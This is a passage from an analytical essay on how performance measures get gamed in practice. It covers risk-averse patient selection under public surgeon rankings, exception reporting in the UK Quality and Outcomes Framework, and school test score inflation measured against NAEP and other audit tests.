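*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) points out that surgeons may avoid sick patients even if the risk adjustment is right on average. A few unlucky deaths can put a surgeon at the bottom of a public ranking and ruin their reputation, while equally good luck brings a smaller benefit. Weak surgeons have another reason to prefer healthy patients. These patients usually survive whoever operates, so a surgeon's lack of skill is harder to see.

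Many surgeons said they avoided sick patients. In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the reports had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. In a New York survey cited by Bridgewater and colleagues, two thirds said they had refused at least one high-risk patient in the previous year, mainly because of public reporting. But the surveys don't show what happened to those patients, some of whom may have found another surgeon.

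To find out whether patients suffered, Dranove and colleagues studied nearly 1.8 million elderly Medicare patients who entered hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Many such patients are candidates for a bypass, and one whom every surgeon refused would still appear in the data. The team compared New York and Pennsylvania, which published similar reports from November 1992, with the other states, using the same difference-in-differences method that Propper's team used on English waiting times. They judged how ill patients had been by their use of hospitals in the year before the heart attack.

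Between 1990 and 1994, average hospital spending in the year before treatment fell by 7% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania, the two reporting states, and hardly changed among bypass patients elsewhere. Among all heart attack patients, it rose by a similar amount in both groups of states. Surgeons in the reporting states were therefore operating on healthier people, although heart attack patients as a whole had not become healthier.

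The reports increased the share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%. All the extra operations went to people who had not been in hospital during the year before their heart attack. The sicker patients, who had been in hospital that year, had fewer angioplasties than before the reports. In an angioplasty, a doctor widens the artery with a balloon.

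The health of these sicker patients got worse. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, compared with an average rate of 9.4%, and they had slightly more repeat heart attacks. Deaths among them also rose in one version of the analysis, but not in another. Healthier patients did slightly better, and hospital costs rose for both groups. One improvement from the reports was that severely ill patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues used as a rough marker of good care. They concluded that the reports did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

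When they repeated the analysis using only patients who had a bypass, as earlier studies had done, they found that the one-year death rate fell by about one percentage point. The reports therefore look beneficial if analysts count only patients who had surgery, but harmful if they also count those who did not.

The study covers at most the first four years of reporting, and past hospital use is a crude measure of illness. When the team compared the two states only with three of their neighbours, the harm to sicker patients remained statistically significant, but the increase in costs did not.

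Peterson and colleagues found no sign that the reports had reduced access to surgery. The share of elderly New Yorkers who left the state for a bypass fell slightly, from 12.5% to 11.3%, and elderly heart attack patients became more likely to have the operation. Dranove and colleagues also found an overall increase, but it was entirely among healthier patients, so a rise in the overall rate does not rule out avoidance of sicker ones. Peterson's data end in 1992, the year New York began naming surgeons.

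### Northern New England's private figures

In 1986, the federal agency that ran Medicare published death rates for 5,500 hospitals. Doctors in northern New England thought the figures were unfair to hospitals with sicker patients, so in 1987 they started the confidential programme to collect their own data and prove the agency wrong. Stephen Plume, one of its founders, told Sipkoff in *Cardiologists Call Collaboration Heart of Effort To Improve Care* that death rates really did differ among the region's hospitals and that patient mix did not explain the differences. *The 30-Year Influence of a Regional Consortium on Quality Improvement* (Iribarne, Leavitt and colleagues, 2020) reports that in about 3,000 early operations, death rates ranged from 2.3% to 5.7% among hospitals and from 2.2% to 9.3% among surgeons.

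In 1990 and 1991, the group gave surgeons feedback on their results, trained staff in quality improvement and arranged visits between hospitals. The feedback reports came out three times a year and gave results for the region, each hospital and each surgeon, with the surgeons' names removed. On the visits, a team watched an operation and noted details such as where the nurses stood and where the staff kept the drugs. Afterwards the visitors told their hosts what they had seen, without criticising it.

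On one visit, the technician who ran the heart-lung machine suggested that changes in a patient's blood count during surgery might affect survival. The group's data confirmed a link between red blood cell counts and deaths, and the hospitals now use that link to decide how low to let the count fall. A hospital could have learned from its death rate alone that something was wrong, but not what to change.

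*A regional intervention to improve the hospital mortality* (O'Connor et al., 1996) reported results for all 23 heart surgeons in the three states. In the 6,488 bypass operations after the programme began, there were 74 fewer deaths than expected, a reduction of 24%. This implies about 308 expected deaths and 234 actual ones. The improvement was similar across kinds of patient.

The study compared results before and after the programme, with no control group, so it cannot show how many of those 74 patients would have survived anyway. Risk adjustment allows for changes in how ill the patients were, but not for better drugs, anaesthetics or techniques that reached every hospital in those years. The 35% fall in risk-adjusted deaths in Massachusetts between 1990 and 1992 suggests such changes may have been large. The study also cannot show which part of the programme helped, as Iribarne and colleagues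 acknowledge.

The region's death rate continued to fall, from 3.4% of patients in 1987–1999 to 1.8% in 2012–2017, even though patients' predicted risk rose. By then the national rate was also 1.8%. The programme may still have had an effect, because surgeons in Virginia, Michigan and elsewhere had set up similar groups that could have lowered the national rate.

### Is private use safer?

The New England programme shows that surgeons will look for faults in their own work, and act on what they find, without being publicly ranked by name. The programme is weaker evidence that confidentiality protected patients, because the New England studies covered only people who had surgery and so could not have detected the kind of harm that Dranove and colleagues found in New York and Pennsylvania. New England's surgeons had less reason to turn sick patients away, since a death would not damage their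 public reputation, but neither O'Connor's study nor Iribarne's measured how often they did.

New York published its figures, but its hospitals also used them to examine their own work, and Shahian and colleagues say it is unclear whether publication or these internal efforts lowered the death rate. Conversely, New England's surgeons might never have collected their figures if a public ranking had not angered them. In a Wisconsin experiment that Bevan and Hamblin cite, public reports also prompted more action than private ones.

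The New England approach may not work everywhere. A group of 23 surgeons is small enough for them to get to know and trust one another. Chassin, quoted by Sipkoff, put the chance of the method working in New York at "about as close to zero as you can get", because the state had too many institutions, too many egos and too much competition. He had a stake in the argument, as a former head of the department that published New York's reports, but competition is a plausible obstacle because hospitals competing for patients have little reason to share what they know.

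Confidential figures also need checking. Every two years, the New England group compared its records with hospital bills to make sure that hospitals had reported every operation and correctly recorded whether each patient left alive. These comparisons made it harder for a surgeon to leave out a death, and they did not require publishing the figures.

### Bristol and the case for publication

Confidential review can protect poor surgeons if the people who see bad results do nothing about them. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, concerns about excess deaths among children having heart surgery went unaddressed for years. Leivaditis and colleagues call it one of the most influential examples of the consequences of too little transparency and oversight. In 2001, the public inquiry concluded that patients should be able to see how a hospital trust and its consultant units perform compared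 with others.

Colleagues may hesitate to act against a surgeon out of loyalty, or because a few deaths could be bad luck. A parent who knows the figures can at least ask about them or go elsewhere. In northern New England, a patient could not find out which surgeon had the 9.3% death rate. Shahian and colleagues regard collaboration like New England's as highly effective, but concede that confidential programmes do not make surgeons accountable to the public.

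Bristol did not test the New England method, and regular visits by outside surgeons might have revealed the problem. But such visits would have helped the children only if someone had the authority and the will to stop the operations. Confidential programmes need a rule for when they must report a bad result to someone outside the group.

### Naming surgeons in England

After the Bristol inquiry, the professional society for British heart surgeons began to report on named individuals. According to *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients*, the society gave no death rates, only whether each surgeon was within the 99.99% confidence limits around the national average. A surgeon with two expected deaths in 100 operations would fall outside such limits only after ten deaths. Limits this wide would hardly ever flag a competent surgeon, but they would miss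 many poor ones. In 2005, The Guardian obtained surgeons' death rates under freedom of information law and published them.

Bridgewater and colleagues looked for signs that heart surgeons in north-west England had begun to avoid risky patients. They compared the four years before April 2001 with the four years after it, when hospital death rates became public and surgeons could expect their own to be published too. The number of high-risk bypass patients rose from 449 to 547 a year, and the number at very high risk stayed about the same. Over the eight years, the death rate fell from 2.4% to 1.8%.

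These figures cover only people who had surgery, so they cannot show whether surgeons refused to operate on others. Nobody outside the hospitals had checked the data, and some of the apparent rise in risk could reflect more thorough recording of patients' illnesses. The region had also given surgeons private feedback since 1997, and Bridgewater and colleagues could not separate the effect of that feedback from the effect of publication.

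In *Effect of public reporting of surgeons’ outcomes on patient selection*, Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018) avoided the main weakness by studying everyone diagnosed with bowel cancer, whether or not they had surgery. Their data covered 111,431 patients in England from 2011 to 2015. In June 2013, the health service began publishing named surgeons' death rates after planned bowel cancer operations. The share of patients who had major surgery was 63.3% before publication began and 63.2% afterwards, and the predicted risk of death for those who had planned operations stayed at 2.7%.

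Surgeons could have gamed the figures by relabelling planned operations as urgent, because the published rates left out urgent cases. But the share of operations recorded as urgent or emergency barely changed, from 15.5% to 15.6%. The death rate within 90 days of a planned operation fell from 2.8% to 2.1%, faster than the existing trend. The rate after urgent or emergency operations did not fall, which suggests that a general improvement in bowel surgery was not the cause. The researchers could not rule out some other change that affected only planned operations.

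This is the best evidence that naming surgeons does not necessarily lead them to avoid sick patients. The finding may not apply in New York, where surgeons compete for patients and income. Hospital results for bowel cancer surgery had been public since 2010, so the study measures only what changed when surgeons' names were added in 2013. It would miss surgeons who had already become more cautious when the hospital results came out.

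### Changing what the reports count

New York still publishes results for hospitals and individual doctors every year, according to the University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative*. The main American society of heart surgeons instead gives star ratings to whole surgical programmes, which spreads responsibility across the team and bases each rating on more operations. Some American authorities have stopped counting heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts cannot pump enough blood. Leivaditis and colleagues report that doctors became less reluctant to treat high-risk patients after this change, though some groups may still go without treatment they need.

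Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting death rates for everyone with an illness rather than only for those who have an operation. If New York published the death rate among all heart attack patients a hospital admitted, the hospital could not improve its figure by refusing some of them surgery, because patients who died without an operation would still count.

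## Paying family doctors by quality indicators

New York's surgeons could improve their published death rates by turning away patients who were sicker than the records showed. In Britain, family doctors' pay has depended partly on quality indicators since April 2004, under the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF). The rules allow a doctor to exclude a patient from the calculation if the doctor thinks a recommended treatment would be wrong for that patient. This protects clinical judgement, but a practice can also use it to raise its score without treating any more patients.

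Most family practices in the UK are small, doctor-owned businesses that treat NHS patients under contract. The QOF originally accounted for 20–25% of their income, according to a review by Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*. *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2008) puts the maximum QOF income for an average four-doctor practice in 2005–06 at about £130,000. The money was part of a deal in which the government wanted better care and both sides agreed that doctors needed higher pay, because morale was low and practices were struggling to recruit. Doctors' incomes rose by about a quarter.

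### From patient records to payment

The original scheme had 146 indicators worth up to 1,050 points, and just over half of the points were for clinical care. Most clinical indicators were percentages, such as the share of heart patients whose blood pressure was under control. A practice earned nothing until it passed a lower threshold. Its points then rose steadily until it reached an upper threshold, and further improvement earned nothing more:

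points = maximum points × (achievement − lower threshold) ÷ (upper threshold − lower threshold)

Achievement is the number of patients for whom the practice met the standard, divided by the number with the condition who remain after exclusions.

In 2005–06, the indicator for blood pressure in coronary heart disease carried 19 points, with thresholds of 25% and 70%. A patient counted as a success if their blood pressure was 150/90 or lower in the previous 15 months. Each point was worth £124.60 to a practice of average size with an average share of heart patients.

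Suppose such a practice has 240 heart patients in its records. It excludes 20 who are terminally ill or cannot tolerate more medication. Of the remaining 220 patients, 132 (60%) have a low enough reading. The practice earns 19 × (60 − 25) ÷ (70 − 25) = 14.8 points, or £1,841. It could reach the upper threshold by treating more patients or by excluding more.

| | Excluded | Eligible | Controlled | Achievement | Points | Payment |
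|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 20 | 220 | 132 | 60% | 14.8 | £1,841 |
| Practice controls 22 more patients' blood pressure | 20 | 220 | 154 | 70% | 19 | £2,367 |
| Practice excludes 32 more patients | 52 | 188 | 132 | 70% | 19 | £2,367 |

The practice earns an extra £526 either way, but the 32 extra exclusions do nothing for anyone's blood pressure.

Exception reporting allowed practices to exclude some patients from the indicators. Without it, a practice could have lost money whenever a doctor decided that a frail patient who kept fainting should take fewer blood pressure tablets. Practices could also exclude patients who refused treatment, which the rules called informed dissent, and those who had ignored three invitations to attend.

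Setting the upper threshold below 100% was also meant to discourage inappropriate treatment. Gravelle and colleagues find that reason odd for harmless activities such as recording blood pressure. *Mind the gap* (2008) argued that once a practice has excluded unsuitable patients, it should have to treat all the others to earn full payment. In the example, the practice can earn the maximum by controlling blood pressure in 154 of its 240 heart patients (64%).

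### What the money bought

Recorded care was already improving before 2004, as doctors adopted national guidelines and set up systems for recalling patients. A study therefore has to show that care improved faster than it would have without the scheme.

In *Effects of pay for performance on the quality of primary care in England* (2009), Stephen Campbell, David Reeves and colleagues reviewed patients' case notes at two points before the scheme began and two points after. In the first year, recorded care improved significantly for asthma and diabetes but not for heart disease. None of the three improved further between the first year and the third. The team thought this was because care was already close to the best achievable level.

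Ho and colleagues brought together estimates for 83 indicators. For each one, they compared recorded care with a projection of the trend from before payment began. The median indicator was 6.1 percentage points above its projected level after one year, but only 0.7 points above after three years.

The gains were largest for tasks that need a separate appointment or special equipment, such as screening diabetic patients' eyes. Performance on these tasks was 24.3 points above trend after one year and 10.1 points above after three. Performance on results such as controlled blood pressure was 2.6 points above trend after one year and 0.7 below after three.

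The projections may be unfair to the scheme. If 90% of patients already receive a check and the figure has been rising by four points a year, the projection reaches 102% after three years. Ho and colleagues left out the 11 indicators for which this happened, but others were close enough to 100% to have little room for improvement. But the same pattern also appeared in some indicators well below 100%.

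Payment tended to raise an indicator more when it had more room for improvement. The QOF's indicators mostly described care that doctors already believed in, so pursuing the points was less likely to harm patients. But for the same reason, many doctors were already giving that care, and the government was paying a good deal for work it would have got anyway. A larger reward would not have changed this, and the QOF already paid more than most such schemes abroad.

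The evidence on patients' health is mixed. By the third year, emergency admissions that good care for the QOF's conditions might have prevented had fallen by about 8% relative to other admissions, though other policies could also have contributed. Deaths from the conditions the QOF covered fell no faster than in a comparison group of other countries.

### Care that earned no points

Payments this large could also have led to effort diversion. The designers tried to prevent it by adding up to 100 points for "holistic care", based on a practice's third-worst result among the disease areas. A practice that neglected several diseases to concentrate on the rest would lose some of those points.

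A 2011 study by Tim Doran's team, included in Ho and colleagues' review, followed 19 indicators that doctors were never paid for. The typical indicator was on trend after one year and 1.9 points below it after three. Simple checks fell 4.3 points below trend, while treatments hardly changed. This is modest evidence that doctors diverted effort from unpaid work. In some studies, paying for a task seemed to help patients outside the scheme too, for example by making doctors more likely to advise them to stop smoking. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, paid and unpaid work did not always compete.

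The losses may have been greater in work that patient records don't capture. Stephen Campbell's team surveyed patients and found that continuity of care, meaning how consistently they saw the same doctor, fell by a small but statistically significant amount after the scheme began. In interviews, many practice staff said that the indicators had drawn attention away from patients' own concerns.

### How many exclusions were gaming?

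*Pay-for-Performance Programs in Family Practices in the United Kingdom* (Doran et al., 2006) found that the typical English practice excluded 6% of its patients in the scheme's first year, though 1% of practices excluded more than 15%. Exclusion rates predicted practices' scores better than any other factor in the study. Removing patients who miss the standard raises a practice's score whether or not there was a good medical reason to remove them, so this link does not show that practices were gaming the scheme.

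*Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes* examined 37 clinical indicators at 8,229 English practices in 2008–09 and found a median exclusion rate of 2.7%. Only 0.44% of patients were excluded because they refused treatment. Rates also varied in ways that make medical sense. Practices excluded about a quarter of heart patients from an indicator for beta-blockers, which can be dangerous for people with asthma, and nobody from several other indicators. According to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Exception Reporting Improves Pay-for-Performance Benefits* (2008), Doran's team concluded that practices rarely used exclusions to hide missed targets.

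Gravelle and colleagues designed a more direct test using 916 Scottish practices. Only practices below the upper threshold could earn more by excluding patients. The payment per point also rose by more than three quarters from the first year to the second, so practices that were below the threshold in the first year had a stronger reason to exclude patients in the second.

After adjusting for differences in patients' age, health and poverty, the team found that these practices did exclude more people. They estimated that the practices had wrongly excluded 0.87% of their patients, or about one exclusion in nine. In the same paper, they also put the exclusion rate at 8.55% and estimated that it would have been 7.25% without the incentive, which makes the wrongful share closer to one in seven. Exclusion rates were also higher where patients had fewer practices to choose from, which is hard to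 explain by patients' medical needs.

These estimates may be too high. A practice above the threshold has no financial reason to record legitimate exclusions, and some doctors have said in interviews that they did not bother. Part of the gap between the two groups could therefore come from under-recording by practices above the threshold. Even if the estimates are accurate, they imply that most exclusions were legitimate.

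The same study found that doctors did a lot of work that earned them no extra income. About 91% of practices reported results above the upper thresholds, and could have treated 11.8% fewer patients without losing income. Gravelle and colleagues take this as a sign of altruism. Some of it may have been caution, since a practice cannot be sure in advance of its final results for the year. But the finding fits badly with the idea that doctors attend only to work that earns them money.

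It also counts against the proposal in *Mind the gap* to set every threshold at 100%. A practice that has passed the upper threshold gains nothing by excluding another patient, but if that threshold were 100%, any practice below it would have a reason to exclude patients.

Besides excluding patients, practices could game the scheme through the readings they recorded. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that blood pressure readings were systematically lower when they counted towards payment than at other times of year, and that they tended to cluster at the target. As with the English ambulance times that clustered at eight minutes, this pattern suggests that staff adjusted what they wrote down.

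### What happened when payment stopped

*Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) compares 12 indicators that stopped earning points in 2014 with six that continued to. Recorded care fell for all 12 in the first year and was still lower after three years, while most of the six hardly changed.

The largest falls were in records of advice, such as telling patients with high blood pressure how to live more healthily. Doctors may well have kept giving this advice after they lost the incentive to record it. Laboratory tests are better evidence of changes in care because the results enter the patient's record automatically. According to the Jersey Evening Post's report on the study, thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 9.2%, and blood sugar tests for people with serious mental illness fell by 37.5%.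 In *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care*, the University of Dundee acknowledged that some of the overall decline may be in documentation, but interpreted the fall in testing as a sign that care itself changed.

Scotland abolished the whole scheme in April 2016 to cut paperwork and give doctors more time with patients, but kept collecting some of the data for three years. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared Scotland's results on 16 indicators with England's, where payment continued. It estimated how far Scotland's results had fallen relative to England's after three years, allowing for earlier trends in both countries.

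| Indicator | Scotland, 2013–14 | Scotland, 2018–19 | Change relative to England | How the information enters the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | 64.9% | 24.3% | −40.2 points | Staff tick a box |
| Foot check in diabetes | 80.0% | 64.4% | −22.8 points | Staff tick a box |
| Blood pressure controlled in patients with hypertension | 79.0% | 65.2% | −13.7 points | Staff enter a reading |
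| Blood sugar below a fairly high limit in diabetes | 78.2% | 75.6% | −5.0 points | Automatically, from the laboratory |
| Drugs to prevent clots in heart disease | 91.7% | 90.1% | −1.4 points, not significant | Mostly by electronic prescription |

After payment ended, recorded performance fell most on the indicators that depended most on staff choosing to fill in the record. A nurse who measures someone's blood pressure can type the result into the notes as ordinary text, where other staff will see it but the indicator will not count it. The QOF's rules treat a patient with no countable reading as a failure, so less careful recording looks the same as worse blood pressure control. Morales and colleagues relied mainly on the blood sugar and treatment indicators, and concluded that ending payment probably harmed actual care slightly.

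The falls in blood pressure control and foot checks are harder to judge. Measuring blood pressure and checking feet take appointment time, and busy staff may have stopped doing some of them. Morales and colleagues suggest looking at prescriptions for blood pressure drugs and hospital admissions for heart attacks, neither of which depends on how a nurse enters a reading.

The loss after payment stops may also be larger than the original gain. Ho and colleagues could compare the two effects for 14 groups of similar indicators. Recorded care was 1.4 points above trend three years after payment began, and 3.9 points below trend three years after it ended. Payment may have weakened doctors' own motivation to keep standards up. Alternatively, the 1.4-point gain may be an underestimate, because it rests on the assumption that care would have kept improving at the same rate without the scheme.

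The loss may be smaller when something replaces the payments. In Tower Hamlets in east London, 29 of 36 practices left the QOF for a local scheme that encouraged more holistic care, with no loss of income. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) found only a small reduction in the practices' QOF results. Morales and colleagues also point to three earlier schemes that had combined payment with other support, and in all three quality held up after payments ended.

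### Retiring indicators

Retiring an indicator once practices reach its upper threshold can be risky. It would save the government from paying for something that nearly every practice does, but the evidence from withdrawn indicators suggests that practices may be doing it partly for the money.

An earlier study found no drop in quality after payment ended for eight indicators, but seven of them covered steps that another paid indicator still required. For example, practices no longer earned points for measuring heart patients' blood pressure, but they still had to measure it to earn points for controlling it. Ending payment for a step is therefore safer when practices still need that step to earn points for the result.

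Pulse's *Large chunk of QOF retired to fund global sum* reports that England retired 32 indicators for 2025–26. The money went into childhood vaccination, the prevention of heart disease and strokes, and the flat payment practices receive for each patient. Many of the retired indicators had paid practices to keep a list of patients with a particular condition. Practices still need an accurate list of people with high blood pressure to earn points for controlling it. But no remaining indicator depends on the lists for cancer or learning disability, so the accuracy of those lists is worth monitoring.

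NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) lists 582 points for the 2026–27 scheme. Pulse's *Global sum increases by 5.4% for GP practices in 2026/27* (2026) reports that each point is worth £227.95 to a practice of average size, so such a practice can earn up to about £133,000. That is close to the 2005–06 figure in cash, but much less after inflation. Doctors' support for the scheme also looks weaker. The BMA's *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)* (2026) notes that NHS England imposed the latest changes after the doctors' negotiating committee had rejected the contract offer.

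The heart disease indicator in the worked example has become stricter. It now also covers stroke patients, and for people under 80 it has a blood pressure limit of 140/90 and thresholds of 40% and 90%. But it leaves out anyone with moderate or severe frailty, so doctors no longer have to exclude these patients one by one. Writing a common exception into the definition saves paperwork and leaves less room for gaming, although the practice still has to judge who is frail.

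Doctors can still exclude other patients, but these exclusions are now called "personalised care adjustments". Doctors must consider each patient individually and record a reason that an auditor could check. They can exclude someone for not responding only after at least two invitations. The health bodies that pay practices may inspect a sample of records, but practices do not routinely have to send in evidence, so the scheme still relies heavily on figures that practices record about themselves.

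NHS England has also begun to reward improvement in three childhood vaccination indicators. Previously, practices in poorer areas often made progress but earned nothing because they stayed below the lower threshold. Under the new rule, a practice that raises its measles vaccination rate among toddlers from 50% to 60% earns five of the 18 points, even though it is still below the usual lower threshold of 86%.

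Morales and colleagues recommend that health services keep collecting data for some time after they retire an indicator. *What Happens When Pay for Performance Incentives Are Withdrawn?*, an interview with a researcher from the 2018 English study, suggests choosing at random which practices lose a payment first. The practices still receiving it would then show what would have happened without the change. Randomisation would not separate changes in care from changes in recording, so researchers would also need a measure that does not depend on what practices write down.

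## School tests checked against a second test

Researchers studying payments to British family doctors have mostly had to rely on the practices' own records, but researchers in American education often also have an audit test. From the 1990s, many states rewarded or punished schools according to their pupils' scores on a state test. Some pupils in those states also took a national test in the same subjects, and nobody's job depended on the results. If pupils had become better readers, scores on both tests should have risen.

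### How scores rise faster than knowledge

In *Measuring Up*, Koretz (2008) explains the problem with the example of a magazine that wants to hire interns with large vocabularies. The magazine can't ask applicants about every word, so it tests them on 40 moderately hard ones, such as "feckless" and "disparage". If it chooses the words carefully, the results will rank the applicants reasonably well. But if someone teaches every applicant those 40 words on the way in, nearly everyone will get a high score, and the magazine will learn almost nothing about their vocabularies.

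The test had no flaw, and the applicants learned the words on it. But their scores no longer represented their knowledge of the thousands of words that were not on the test. Koretz calls this score inflation, meaning that scores rise more than knowledge of the whole subject does.

Suppose there are 10,000 words of suitable difficulty, and an applicant knows half of them. A second test uses 40 different words from the same 10,000.

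| | Words known | Expected score on first test | Expected score on second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any preparation | 5,000 | 20 out of 40 | 20 out of 40 |
| After a lesson on the first test's words | 5,020 | 40 out of 40 | 20 out of 40 |
| After learning 1,000 words by wide reading | 6,000 | 24 out of 40 | 24 out of 40 |

On the first test alone, the short lesson looks five times as effective as the wide reading, but the second test shows that only the reading noticeably improved the applicant's vocabulary.

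*Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) describes two main ways, besides cheating, that teachers can inflate scores. One is reallocation, a form of effort diversion within a single subject, in which a teacher spends more time on topics that the test emphasises and less on others that also matter. The other is coaching, which exploits incidental features of the test. For example, a guide to the Massachusetts test advised pupils to memorise common sets of whole numbers that fit Pythagoras' theorem, such as 3, 4 and 5. A pupil who did so could answer some questions without being able to use the theorem.

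Neither practice is always harmful. If a test shows that pupils are weak at algebra, officials will want teachers to spend more time on it. Spending a few minutes showing young children how to fill in a machine-read answer sheet can make their scores more accurate.

Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that matching a test closely to the official curriculum isn't enough to prevent score inflation, though many officials hoped it would be. Even a well-matched test covers only a sample of what pupils should learn, and teachers can still concentrate on that sample.

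### The National Assessment of Educational Progress

Many American studies use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme, as the audit test. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) describes how it worked at the time. NAEP tested a nationally representative sample of schools, and most states had a larger sample of their own schools take part to get reliable state results. Trained administrators gave the test instead of the pupils' own teachers. Each pupil answered only some of the questions for their grade, so the full set could cover far more of the subject than one child could get through in the time available.

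This works because NAEP only has to estimate averages. If 3,000 pupils each answer a tenth of the questions, each question gets about 300 answers. The drawback is that NAEP produced no scores for individual pupils, schools or districts, and it did not test every subject or grade each year.

These features make NAEP hard to teach to. Many teachers never have a class that takes it. Those who do can't know which questions each child will get, and they don't get a score for their class. Preparing pupils for everything that might be on NAEP would mean teaching most of the subject.

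The Texas state test was far easier to prepare for. Teachers gave it to their own pupils, and the state released the questions every year. The next year's questions were new but closely resembled the old ones.

### Kentucky

Kentucky introduced a new state test in 1992 and set a 20-year goal of bringing every pupil to a "proficient" standard, according to Education Week (2001). Schools faced financial rewards and sanctions depending on how their scores changed. The test was one of several attempts to avoid the score inflation common on multiple-choice tests by using performance assessments, in which pupils carry out a task, such as writing an explanation, instead of picking an answer.

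*The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1999) examined whether the large gains on Kentucky's state test were real. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test but fell slightly on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Koretz told Education Week (2008) that NAEP had shown the state gains to be "bogus".

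Kentucky's teachers had a similar impression. In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), they attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. Replacing multiple-choice questions had evidently not been enough to prevent score inflation.

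Kentucky's fourth graders later improved their NAEP reading scores, between 1994 and 1998, but the state had left some pupils with disabilities out of the 1998 test, which could have raised the average. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's reading test, and found that the gain was as large as it had first appeared. The inflated scores of the first two years therefore don't show that Kentucky's schools failed to improve over a longer period, although the later gain may have had nothing to do with the state test.

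### The "Texas miracle"

In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and scores affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. The gains in the 1990s were so large that people called them the "Texas miracle". Klein and colleagues compared them with gains on NAEP using effect sizes, which are the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. Being in a small class raised third graders' reading scores in Tennessee by about 0.25 standard deviations.

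Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the pupils' ethnic group. On NAEP, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. These gains were less than half as large as those on the state test, and about the same as the gains of pupils across the country.

The mathematics results were more favourable. Fourth graders in Texas gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, well above the national gain, though they gained even more on the state test. Eighth graders improved only slightly more on NAEP than pupils elsewhere. In a separate analysis of 44 states, reported by Education Week (2000), Texas had the second-highest average yearly gain on NAEP between 1990 and 1996. Texas pupils had made some real progress, but their state test scores greatly exaggerated it.

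The two tests also gave different results for the gap between white and black pupils. On NAEP, the gap in fourth-grade reading was one standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than in 1994. On the state test, it was about half as large and shrinking. Some pupils had reached the top of the state test's range, which would have narrowed the gap by hiding how far ahead they were. But this would also have held down the state test's overall gains, so it can't explain why those gains were larger than NAEP's.

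Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. The table shows the correlations between tests. A correlation of 1 means two tests rank pupils or schools in the same order, and 0 means their results are unrelated.

| Tests compared | Correlation between pupils' scores | Correlation between schools' averages |
|---|---|---|
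| Independent maths and independent science | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| State maths and state reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| State maths and independent maths | 0.46 | 0.02 |

Texas was judging schools by its state maths test, which gave some idea of which pupils were good at maths but almost none of which schools were. The correlation between schools' scores on the state test and on a second test was 0.02, though with only 20 schools the true value could have been nearly 0.5. The schools were also not typical of the state. Klein and colleagues were therefore reluctant to draw conclusions about Texas, but they recommended that states regularly use audit tests.

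Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects that scores should rise faster on a test matched to the Texas curriculum than on a general national one. This is a reasonable explanation for part of the difference, especially in maths, where states may teach topics in a different order. It is less convincing for reading, because a child who has become a much better reader should also do better on a national test. Klein and colleagues could not establish why the scores diverged, but thought narrow preparation for the state test was a plausible cause.

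### Chicago's two tests

Chicago attached consequences to an existing test, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, in the 1996–97 school year. Pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade had to reach a minimum score to move up. Those who failed went to summer school and could try again. Schools where fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs. The city put 71 elementary schools on probation that year.

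Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, found that Chicago's scores rose sharply compared with both the city's earlier trend and other large Midwestern cities. *High Stakes in Chicago*, Jacob's article for Education Next, reports that by 2000 maths scores were about 0.3 standard deviations above the earlier trend and reading scores about 0.2 above it. Scores in the comparison cities hardly changed.

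Chicago's pupils also took an Illinois state test that had no bearing on promotion or probation. Their scores on that test rose during the 1990s, but in third and sixth grade the rise began before the new policy and did not speed up when the policy started. Jacob concluded that the policy had not raised younger pupils' performance on the low-stakes test. Comparing only the start and end of the decade would miss this timing and suggest that the gains were real.

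On the Iowa test, pupils improved by about seven percentage points on questions about computation and basic number concepts, but only 4.3 points on problem-solving questions. The Iowa test gave computation more weight than the Illinois test did, and computation may also be easier to teach. Pupils also left fewer questions blank, and the share of eighth graders who finished the maths test rose from 58% in 1994 to nearly 63% in 1998. Extra guessing could explain only a small part of the gains.

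Jacob and Koretz disagree about what such narrow improvements are worth. Koretz has written that better mastery of the tested sample is "of no interest" unless it shows better mastery of the subject. Jacob replies that a child who has learned to add fractions has learned something useful, even if the gain does not carry over to another test. Jacob is right that narrow learning can help a child, but an official who reads the Iowa score as a measure of mathematics in general will still overestimate how much pupils have learned.

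### Catching teachers who cheat

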